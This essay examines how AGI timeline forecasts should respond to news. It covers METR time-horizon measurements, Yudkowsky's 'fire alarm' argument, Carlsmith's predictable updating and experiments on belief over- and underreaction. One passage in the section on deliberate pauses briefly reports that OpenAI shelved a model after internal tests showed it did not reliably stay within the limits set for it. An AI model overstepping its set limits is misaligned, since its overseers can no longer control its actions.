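METR's 50% time horizons seem to support this change of mood, but forecasters at the time did not have all these numbers. The horizons were 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR remeasured both models on a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

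Greenblatt's evidence still holds after the change, because 214 minutes is less than half of 8 hours. But the apparent gain over the autumn is smaller. The horizon more than doubled in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 according to the original figures, but grew by half according to the later ones, which is a doubling time of about six months. People who were amazed in December were partly reacting to an August measurement that had been too low.

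METR then found a problem with its statistical method. It reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) that a correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figures of 214 and 320 minutes predate that correction, but the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was listed on METR's page in April, after the correction, so the three figures are not strictly comparable.

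Opus 4.5 also looked less impressive when judged by the length of tasks it could complete 80% of the time. In its statement *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR put this horizon at only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR added that it had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit on the 50% figure.

By February 2026, METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). If horizons double every four months, that range covers about fifteen months of progress. David Rein of METR warned people to take the phrase "extremely noisy" literally. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

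A single result of this kind is weak evidence about whether the previous quarter was fast or slow. After GPT-5, Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days. At that pace, the revised 214 minutes would grow to about seven and a half hours by the time of Opus 4.6. That is well inside METR's interval, so the chart alone gave him little reason to change his mind.

He changed it anyway, because AI had done so well on very large software tasks. In April 2026, Redwood Research published his new estimate of a little below 30% for the probability of full automation by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. He had also expected AI to progress slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to go a good deal faster. His forecast was roughly back to where it had been at the start of 2025. This doesn't make the August change a mistake, because in August he had seen a prediction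 of fast progress fail and had not yet seen the later evidence.

A later test suggests that the disappointment with the models of mid-2025 had some basis. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no improvement distinguishable from random noise, so someone who said then that AI could not yet contribute to this kind of research would have been right. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, which are modest given METR's estimate that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%.

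### Quiet for other reasons

Steady progress can be invisible until AI becomes good enough to be useful. Wiblin thinks the agents of late 2025 had simply become less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the job only 5% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. A user who tried the agent occasionally would see it fail for years and then suddenly start to work. Wiblin says agents reached this point without any visible progress on continual learning, which many people had considered essential.

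Companies also keep their best models to themselves for a while. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. Until then, outsiders could not count that model's abilities as progress. In the example with two worlds, suppose there is a 30% chance, in either world, that companies will hold everything back for a year. A year without visible progress then lowers the probability of the fast world to 41% instead of 27%.

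Deliberate pauses can weaken the evidence further, because companies are more likely to pause when their models alarm them. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI set for it. Someone who saw only that no new model came out in October might have inferred that progress was slow, even though the model existed and its abilities were part of the reason OpenAI held it back.

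Suppose a secret pause is 30% likely in any quarter of the fast world and 5% likely in the slow one. A silent quarter then lowers the forecaster's probability of the fast world only from 50% to 48%. If the company announces the pause, her probability rises to 86% on these invented numbers. She should also allow for the delay the pause causes, which may push her date later even as she becomes more confident that the technology is advancing quickly.

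Tests also stop showing progress when AI becomes too good for them. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 16 hours, at the upper edge of METR's range, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the result still set off a weekend of excitement on social media. A much better model might have scored about the same, so flat scores over the following months would have been very weak evidence that progress had slowed.

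On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at work that calls for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

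These are failures at specific tasks, so they are stronger evidence than a mere lack of visible progress. How much they count depends on what the fast forecasts predicted. A forecaster who thought AI would be designing useful tests by now should move their forecast later. One who expected AI to acquire judgment last, after it had automated most of the coding, would not be surprised by these failures.

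Even a reliable chart can mislead if equal steps on its scale are not equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If Fithian is right, the models of 2025 kept doubling their horizons on the harder part of the scale, and their progress was more impressive than it looked. Forecasters who revised their forecasts that autumn can't be blamed for missing this, because they didn't have his analysis.

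### Waiting for a fire alarm

Some people think a lack of visible progress gives us almost no evidence about how close AGI is. The best-known argument for this is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

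Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. About 75% of students reported the smoke when they were alone, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people stay put because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps by making it socially acceptable to leave. He predicts that no event before AGI itself will do the same for AI, because people will always be able to dispute what the signs of it mean.

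Yudkowsky's historical examples involve the people best placed to know. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. Yudkowsky explains that "fifty years" often means only that the speaker can't yet see how to do it, which can be as true two years before an invention as fifty years before. Most experts are even worse placed to predict an invention, because it arrives when the best-informed group is ready, and they don't belong to that group.

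He is saying that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose there is a 90% chance that leading experts would sound unimpressed if AGI were two years away, and a 95% chance if it were twenty years away. Hearing them sound unimpressed should then lower a forecaster's probability of AGI within two years from 20% to 19%.

The argument applies to exciting news too. Yudkowsky thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. He took AlphaGo's later victories at Go more seriously because AlphaGo used more general methods, but he did not think anyone could tell from them how many years away AGI was. A forecaster who accepts his argument should ignore most quarters without visible progress and adjust their forecast only slightly after most breakthroughs.

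Yudkowsky's cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because he picked inventions that surprised their own inventors and did not count the ones that people saw coming. The cases also show what people said, which is different from what anyone could have measured. Yudkowsky accepts that historians can find signs that flight and nuclear energy were near, but argues that people at the time could not tell which signs mattered. AI forecasters have the same difficulty, but unlike Fermi, they have several years of scores on the same tests.

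Yudkowsky describes a panel of famous AI researchers who agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One was confident that AI would not get from 50 or 60% to 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later a system reached about 70%, which didn't refute the prediction. But the panel's hesitation is a problem for anyone who treats a lack of visible progress as evidence, because experts who can't say what AI won't be able to do within two years have no basis for saying how surprising two years without any would be.

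Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) agrees with about half of this but thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thinks that when people escape danger, it is rarely because one signal convinced everybody. Usually someone mentions a smell, someone else goes to look, and concern builds from there.

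She gives several examples of people acting on risks without any alarm. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA also started with a few researchers, whom other scientists opposed up to the Asilomar conference on the subject. Even the atomic bombing of Hiroshima did not settle what to do, since Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

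Grace thinks the evidence about AGI will keep changing until AGI arrives, and that people should read the signs as they come. If she is right, a quiet period is some evidence that AGI isn't near, because signs would probably be building up if it were. But she also thinks people show less fear around others than they feel, so forecasters should give less weight to how calm other people seem. Most of her examples are about how concern spreads, often over a danger that already existed and that scientists could study. They are less helpful for judging whether measurable signs precede an invention.

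The events of late 2025 partly support each of them. Karpathy said "decade" two months before tools came out that changed his mind, much as Wright said "fifty years" shortly before he flew, although working agents are a far smaller achievement than AGI. The Epoch index had been rising quickly the whole time, so a forecaster who followed the test scores that October had better evidence than one who followed the mood of the experts.

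## How much a rational forecast may move

To judge whether Karpathy's turnabout in late 2025 was too large, an outsider would need to know what he had seen and what he had expected to see. But some limits on rational changes of mind apply whatever the news was, and anyone can check them using only a forecaster's numbers.

### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

Under the martingale property, a rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

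Take the forecaster whose 25% chance of AGI within five years rose to 50% when an AI completed a month-long software project. Her estimates had given the feat a 30% chance overall, and failure would have lowered her forecast to about 14%. The weighted average of the two results is her starting point:

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 14.3% = 25%

The proof takes one line. Let A be the event she is forecasting, and let e stand for each thing she might observe, exactly one of which will happen. If she observes e, her probability for A becomes P(A | e). The chance of e multiplied by that probability is the chance that e and A both happen. Adding these up over every possible observation gives the total chance of A:

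Σ P(e) × P(A | e) = Σ P(A and e) = P(A)

A rational forecaster can often predict which way her forecast will move. In the example, it has a 70% chance of moving down. She still has no reason to lower it in advance, because the less likely upward move would be much bigger, at 25 points compared with 11.

The same rule limits the probability she can give to a large rise in her forecast. If she is at 10%, she can't think she has more than a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%, because those futures alone would bring her average above 10%.

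### Why the median slips anyway

A forecast's median date for AGI can move later every year that AGI fails to arrive, and this does not violate the martingale property. The property rules out predictable drift in the probability of a fixed event, such as arrival by January 2033, but it does not require the median date to stay the same on average.

Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve, divided by presidential terms, gives AGI a 63% chance of arriving by January 2033. By the end of the current term, the forecast for that date will have gone one of two ways. There is a 28% chance that AGI will have arrived, which makes the probability 100%. There is a 72% chance that it won't have, which leaves 49%. The average is the original forecast:

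0.28 × 100% + 0.72 × 49% = 63%

The median behaves differently, moving from 2030 to 2033 if the term ends without AGI. If AGI arrives during the term, the median becomes the actual date, perhaps early 2028. The average of these dates, weighted by their probabilities, is late 2031. Someone who holds this curve should therefore expect her future median to be later on average, but this gives her no reason to change her median now.

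Unlike the median, the average date obeys the rule. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in year 1, a 25% chance in year 3 and a 35% chance in year 20. Her median is year 3 and her average is just over year 8. If year 1 passes without AGI, her median moves to year 20 and her average to about year 13. Weighting this outcome and the arrival of AGI in year 1 by their probabilities, her expected future average is still just over year 8, but her expected future median is past year 12. Few forecasters publish an average, though, because any probability that AGI never arrives makes it infinite.

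The rule applies only if the event stays the same. "AGI within five years" describes a different event each year, because the five-year period starts a year later.

### Should you worry now if you expect to worry later?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the martingale property in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* to criticise a common pattern. A model such as GPT-4 comes out, people try it, and many who weren't worried about AI become much more worried. His subject was the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the reasoning works for dates as well. It has four premises:

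1. You expect AI to become much more capable in the next few years.
2. You expect that seeing such AI would make you more worried than you are today.
3. You would trust that later judgment more than your present one.
4. The chance of reassuring news is too small, or its effect too weak, to balance the extra worry.

If all four hold, the average of your future probabilities is higher than your present one, and you should be more worried now.

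In Carlsmith's example, you think it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". You would give a 50% chance to catastrophe if it is and 10% if it isn't, so your forecast today should be 42%. But GPT-6 seems remote, so you guess that a frighteningly clever model would bring you only to 20%, and you say 18%. Someone could exploit this. Since you value a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe at $20 in that scenario, you would agree to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary. On the day, you would value the ticket at $50 and still have to hand it over for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting the winnings.)

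He had made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the necessary kind of AI would exist by then. These estimates implied that if such AI did exist, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate, though when he made it he should have thought such an increase less likely than not.

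The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether the premises hold for a particular person. One objection is that worry can rise and fall without any overall trend. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the case for catastrophe seems oddly specific. Such swings are compatible with the rule if they average out, but a forecaster shouldn't expect many of them. A forecaster at 20% has at most a two in three chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven in eight chance of ever falling back to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times is therefore less than half a percent, so anyone who expects to alternate between the two numbers all year is making a mistake.

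A small predictable rise can also be rational. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign at the one-mile point and raise their estimate of the risk to 10%, although they will probably survive. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in the same position and can expect to become slightly more worried as AGI gets closer, but the example doesn't justify a jump to 50%.

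People also learn by thinking. The proof assumes that a forecaster has already worked out everything her knowledge implies, which nobody has. Kokotajlo could hardly have allowed for the argument that moved his forecast to 2028 before he heard it. A jump that is very improbable under the rule may therefore mean that the earlier forecast was bad. Carlsmith advises people in this position to admit the mistake and change their forecast. Someone who once gave catastrophe a chance of one in five million, and now thinks 20% is right, shouldn't keep the lower number to look consistent.

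Expecting to have a gut reaction later may also be no reason to change a forecast now. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today. Carlsmith describes feeling more inclined to think he lived in a simulation after he saw a paper in which 25 AI agents inhabited a small simulated town. A friend had predicted such things months earlier and he had agreed, so the paper should hardly have moved him. He still tends to trust his later self about AI because that self will have seen more. This trust is reasonable if he will have studied the later system, but less so if he will have only a first impression, like the public's disappointment with GPT-5.

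The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who expects to lengthen her timeline after the next quiet spell. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance. She thinks the next six months are 70% likely to be quiet, in which case she would lower her forecast to 35%. To be consistent, she must be ready to raise it to about 52% if they aren't quiet. If she would raise it only to 45%, her expected forecast is 38%, and she should either lower her forecast to 38% now or plan a smaller cut after a quiet spell. If she expects only her median to slip, she may have nothing to correct.

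### Movement must pay for itself in certainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses the martingale property to build a test that requires only a forecaster's successive probabilities. Rational forecasters revise their probabilities because they are learning, so on average they should become more certain as they revise. A forecaster who keeps making large revisions without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

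The test compares two quantities. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

If p is the forecast probability, uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero when p is 0% or 100%. The reduction in uncertainty over a period is its value at the start minus its value at the end. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty, over any period and for any kind of news.

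This follows from the martingale property. For a single change from p to q, a little algebra gives:

movement − reduction = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the changes extends the result to a whole series of forecasts. No uncertainty remains once the question is answered, so the expected movement from the first forecast to the answer is p₀ × (1 − p₀).

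Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this in the 2019 draft of their paper with someone who watches two fair coins land one after the other and forecasts the chance of two heads.

| Coins | Probability of two heads | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

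The four outcomes are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16. No single outcome has a movement of 3/16, so the equality holds only on average.

The test squares each change in the forecast, so one change of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to movement, while ten changes of one point add 0.001 in total. Without squaring, the test would set no limit, because a rational forecaster can make a very large number of tiny changes.

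### What three thousand forecasters did

In the same draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2014, in which 3,408 people gave 593,218 probabilities on 291 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and 64% of the forecasters showed some excess movement.

Excess movement seems to be a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between their excess in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Careless typing can't easily explain the excess, because the random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points around a true belief of 50%. But the organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so professional forecasters might do better.

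Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to the rational standard. Across nearly 300,000 sporting events, they moved 4.6% too much, and only 1.2% too much after the economists removed very small trades. This may be because combining many opinions cancels some of the excess movement, although a betting market also rewards people for correcting one another.

A small bias can produce excess movement like the forecasters'. In simulations where each signal was right 75% of the time, simulated people who treated every signal as 15% stronger than it was, on a logarithmic scale, moved 16% too much. Those who gave their existing odds 5% too little weight on the same scale moved 14% too much, because they kept forgetting a little of what they had learned. The overall figure can also hide errors in opposite directions, since Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from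 Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

Forecasters are more often judged on calibration, meaning whether the things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who remembered only the latest signal could be well calibrated and still change her forecasts far too much. Measuring calibration also requires many resolved questions, and the arrival of AGI will be only one.

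### A single series proves very little

Imagine a forecaster whose probabilities for AGI by 2030, over five successive updates, are 50%, 60%, 35%, 20% and 40%. She looks erratic. Her changes are 10, 25, 15 and 20 points, so her movement is:

0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.135

The forecaster's uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24, and her forecast has moved more than thirteen times as much as that. But movement and the reduction in uncertainty have to match only on average, and a rational forecaster can easily get a run of news that points in different directions.

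To call a single series of forecasts irrational, a critic has to show that a rational forecaster would rarely move so much. For a rational forecast that starts at 50%, the simplest proof shows that total movement reaches 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin use more elaborate proofs to lower the limit from 5 to 2.69 and then to 2.065, and their numerical work suggests the true limit is about 1.31. The imaginary forecaster's total movement of 0.135 is about a tenth of that. She would have to swing between 25% and 75% more than five times to reach 1.31.

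These limits allow for even the strangest possible sequence of news. In the simulation with 75% accurate signals, only 5% of rational series moved more than about 0.65, but even that is almost five times her total. A critic could pool many forecasters, but the economists' rule of thumb is to use an ordinary statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. That would take 23 series like hers, and they should be independent, but AI forecasters' series aren't.

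It is even harder to prove from one series of forecasts that a forecaster moved too little. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance of AGI by a fixed date four years away, assumes a constant hazard rate, and AGI doesn't arrive by then. Her forecast falls to zero in 48 small monthly steps, and its total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is only about 0.005. The average for a rational forecaster is 0.25, but most of that comes from the futures in which AGI arrives and her forecast jumps to 100%. A sensible forecast therefore declines slowly and smoothly when the event doesn't happen.

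### Judging a moving date

Most people in AI publish dates rather than probabilities for a fixed year, and the test doesn't work for dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, some set of possible outcomes and news would make a rational person very likely to produce it. A change of 0.5 in a probability is always large because probabilities run from 0 to 1, but dates have no fixed scale for judging whether a change of five years is large.

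Suppose a forecaster's average date for AGI is 2040. She thinks the next report is 99% likely to move that average five years earlier and 1% likely to reveal an obstacle that moves it 495 years later. The two possibilities balance, so her forecast is rational even though she will almost certainly move it five years earlier. Because AGI can't arrive in the past, there is a limit to how likely she can think a large delay is. If her average date is 14 years away, she can't give more than a 50% chance to its ever moving to 28 years from today. No such cap applies to the median, which she is more likely to publish.

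To judge whether a forecast has moved too much, a critic needs its variance, the average squared distance between the possible dates and their mean. The expected movement of the average date, measured as the sum of its squared changes, equals the expected reduction in variance. If a forecaster's standard deviation is 20 years, her variance is 400, and a five-year shift adds 25 to her movement, a sixteenth of what she should expect over the life of the forecast. If her standard deviation is 3 years, her variance is 9, and the same shift is nearly three times her expected total.

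According to Ord's essay for Forethought, the average Metaculus date for AGI moved about 40 years earlier over a five-year period. A forecaster who had been sure of the date to within a decade would be admitting a serious error by changing it that much, but for one whose standard deviation was 40 years, the same change would be a large but unremarkable update. The two dates alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

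Critics who cite Kokotajlo's shifting medians as proof of incompetence therefore need more evidence. Some of the shift comes from time passing, and his 80% interval spans more than two decades, which is wide enough to allow for the rest. It is fairer to check how his probability for a fixed date changed. His median of 2028 in April 2025 implies at least a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and by March 2026 he gave 28%. Treated as a single drop from 50%, that is a movement (the squared change) of about 0.05. Even a drop from 60% would make it only 0.10, far too little to call irrational.

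This is a weak defence, because a forecaster can pass the test and still be badly wrong. Someone who starts with a mistaken view of AI and updates perfectly from there will show no excess movement. The test also assumes that forecasts change because of news, while several of Lifland's changes came from corrections to his own model. Specific predictions that failed are better evidence that a forecaster is unreliable, and so are repeated corrections in the same direction. After two or three such corrections, the forecaster should have expected the next one and moved in advance.

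## Why people overreact to some news and underreact to other news

A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is probably underreacting to news, and one whose forecast keeps swinging back is probably overreacting. Experiments have found both errors, often in the same people. Which error a person makes depends partly on how strong the news is.

### Weak signals seem stronger than they are

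Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 people to guess which of two decks of cards a computer had chosen. One deck had more diamonds, the other had more spades, and the computer was equally likely to choose either. Participants saw one card from the chosen deck and then gave a probability for each deck. A diamond is strong evidence for the first deck if the decks are 95% and 5% diamonds, but almost no evidence if they are 51% and 49%. The economists tested 16 strengths of evidence across roughly this range.

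Nearly everyone revised their estimates in the right direction. But on average they treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as only about two-thirds as strong. They tended to overreact to signals that were right less than 64% of the time and underreact to signals that were right more often than that.

The economists fitted a rule to these answers using log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale a 50% belief is zero, and the strength of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The rule is:

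perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

For someone who starts at 50%, the correct new belief equals the share of the time the signal is right. The table compares this correct belief with the one the rule predicts.

| Correct new belief | Belief under the fitted rule |
| --- | --- |
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

The errors at the top of the table look tiny, but they matter if a forecaster makes them every week.

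Augenblick and colleagues think people can easily tell which way a card points but are unsure how much to change their estimate, so they treat its strength as closer to middling than it is. The effect was larger in people whose answers were more erratic, in people who did worse on a short test of careful thinking, and in the early rounds, which supports this explanation. It also explains why psychologists long believed that people mostly underreact. None of the 21 papers in a survey of older experiments tested a single signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

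The economists then tested a more everyday situation by asking 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win as an imaginary game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket has little effect on the odds, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

People also pay too much for weak evidence and buy too little strong evidence. In a 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards as evidence before making a guess. When a card was right only 55% of the time, most participants bought at least one, although it cost more than it was worth. When a card was right 73% of the time, buying three was the best choice, but 81% bought fewer. Someone who reads every rumour about the next AI model but skips the long technical reports may be making the same mistake.

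### Too much movement early, too little late

The participants in these experiments had little money at stake, so the economists also looked at betting and financial markets. Nobody knows how strong each piece of news in a market is, so the economists used the time left until the outcome as a stand-in. A goal or a price change usually reveals more near the end. They compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell, because the two should match on average if prices are rational.

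In more than five million bets on five sports, prices moved too much early in games and too little later. When hardly any information was arriving, the excess movement was about equal to a belief rising three percentage points and then falling back.

Options on the S&P 500 share index, which work like bets on where the index will stand on a set date, showed the same pattern. Three or four months before that date, a day's news barely reduced the uncertainty, yet the probabilities implied by option prices kept moving back and forth. From about ten trading days before the date, the probabilities moved too little instead. This evidence is harder to interpret than the experiment because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, but the pattern remained after the economists tried many ways of allowing for this.

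An ordinary week's news should change a forecast of AGI in the 2030s only slightly, because the outcome is still far off. If AI forecasters behave like these option markets, they revise their forecasts too much now and will revise them too little when AGI is close. This is only an analogy, because the option prices covered months and AI forecasts cover years.

### Thirteen quiet weeks

The forecaster in the earlier example gives equal chances to fast and slow AI progress, and expects an average of two visible breakthroughs a year if it is fast and one if it is slow. A quarter without a breakthrough should shift her log odds toward slow progress by 0.25, which raises her belief in it from 50% to 56%. If she checks the news every week, she sees 13 signals that should each shift her log odds by about 0.019, but the fitted rule more than doubles each shift.

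| How she reads the silence | Belief in slow progress after a quarter | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly | 56% | 73% |
| As one signal a quarter | 58% | 77% |
| As one signal a month | 60% | 83% |
| As one signal a week | 64% | 91% |

All four readers have the same evidence, since none of them has seen anything. But after one quarter the weekly reader has changed her view more than twice as much as she should have, and after a year she is nearly certain that progress is slow.

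A breakthrough would only partly correct her estimate. It doubles the odds of fast progress, and the rule slightly shrinks fairly strong signals like this. If the year brings two breakthroughs, the average for the fast world, the weekly reader should end it at 60% for fast progress. Under the rule she ends it at 29%, because she has overreacted to fifty quiet weeks and slightly underreacted to the two breakthroughs.

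These figures illustrate the mechanism and were not measured in real people. Augenblick and colleagues fitted the rule to people who saw one card. They also found that people underweight the number of signals, since participants reacted less to three cards shown at once than to a single card as strong as the three combined. If the same is true of news spread over weeks, the weekly reader would end up below 64%. The economists also point out that the predicted overreaction depends on how one divides a stream of news into signals, and a real forecaster may not divide it by week.

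She might also ignore an empty week altogether. When the two decks were identical, so that the card meant nothing, 96% of participants correctly stayed at exactly 50%. Nobody has run the experiment on AI forecasts. It gives good reason to suspect that frequent checking exaggerates a lull, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Forgetting the long trend

Another error concerns what people already believed before the news arrived. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model someone who reads new evidence correctly but gives too little weight to her earlier belief:

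new odds = (old odds)^α × likelihood ratio

With α equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. The smaller α is, the more of her earlier belief she loses at each update.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked two groups how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told the first group that he came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the second that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. However strongly the description suggested an engineer, the second group's odds should have been about 5.4 times the first group's. Across five such descriptions, the groups' average answers were 50% and 55% respectively, so the second group's odds were only 1.2 times as high.

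Base-rate neglect can make a person less confident in a belief after she sees weak evidence for it. Suppose she is 90% sure that AI progress is fast and sees a result that is 1.1 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Her confidence should rise to 91%. If α, the exponent she applies to her prior odds, is 0.8 instead of 1, it falls to 86%, because underweighting her prior lowers her confidence more than the new evidence raises it.

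Old evidence also loses weight with every update. With α at 0.95, a forecaster who updates weekly gives a January result only half its proper weight by April and 7% by the following January. She never becomes certain of anything, however much evidence she sees, because her belief always rests on the last few months. On average her beliefs are too moderate, even though they move too much.

Someone like this would follow the latest model release and forget the trend behind it. The public mood swung in much this way between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that doesn't prove AI forecasters behave this way, since nobody has estimated α for them.

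There is also some evidence against the idea. Augenblick and colleagues repeated their card experiment with another 500 people and varied the starting probability. These participants gave the starting probability 98% of its proper weight, and neglected it only when the card was a strong signal. If so, base-rate neglect would do little harm during a run of quiet weeks. But the participants had just read the starting probability on a screen. A forecaster has to work hers out from what she remembers of several years of AI progress, so she may well neglect it more.

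### Telling a slowdown from a bad month

Asking whether AI progress has slowed means asking whether one regime has replaced another. Massey and Wu (2005) studied a simple version of this problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer draws balls from a mostly red urn, but before any draw it may switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants know what is in the urns and how likely a switch is.

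The right response to a blue ball depends heavily on those two facts. If the urns are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 2% before each draw, a blue ball on the first draw should raise the probability that the computer has switched from 2% to 3%. If the urns are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20%, the same blue ball should raise it from 20% to 69%.

Participants paid too much attention to the ball and too little to the system that produced it. Massey and Wu call this system neglect. Participants were most prone to overreact when switches were rare and the balls were weak evidence, and most prone to underreact when switches were common and the balls were strong evidence.

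This pattern is relative, so people can underreact or overreact overall and still show it. When 40 students gave probabilities, their typical response was too small in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the shortfall was greatest where switches were most common and the evidence was clearest. When 50 students instead predicted the colour of the next ball, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. On average, they did so too early in the stable, noisy condition, when the probability of a switch was only 11%, and too late in the unstable, precise condition, when it was 90%.

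In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), Carnegie Mellon University's Yucheng Liang and two coauthors report that people underreact to signals when they infer the underlying state of things but overreact to the same signals when they forecast outcomes. A forecaster could therefore be too slow to accept that the pace of AI progress has changed, yet move her date for AGI too far in response to the same news.

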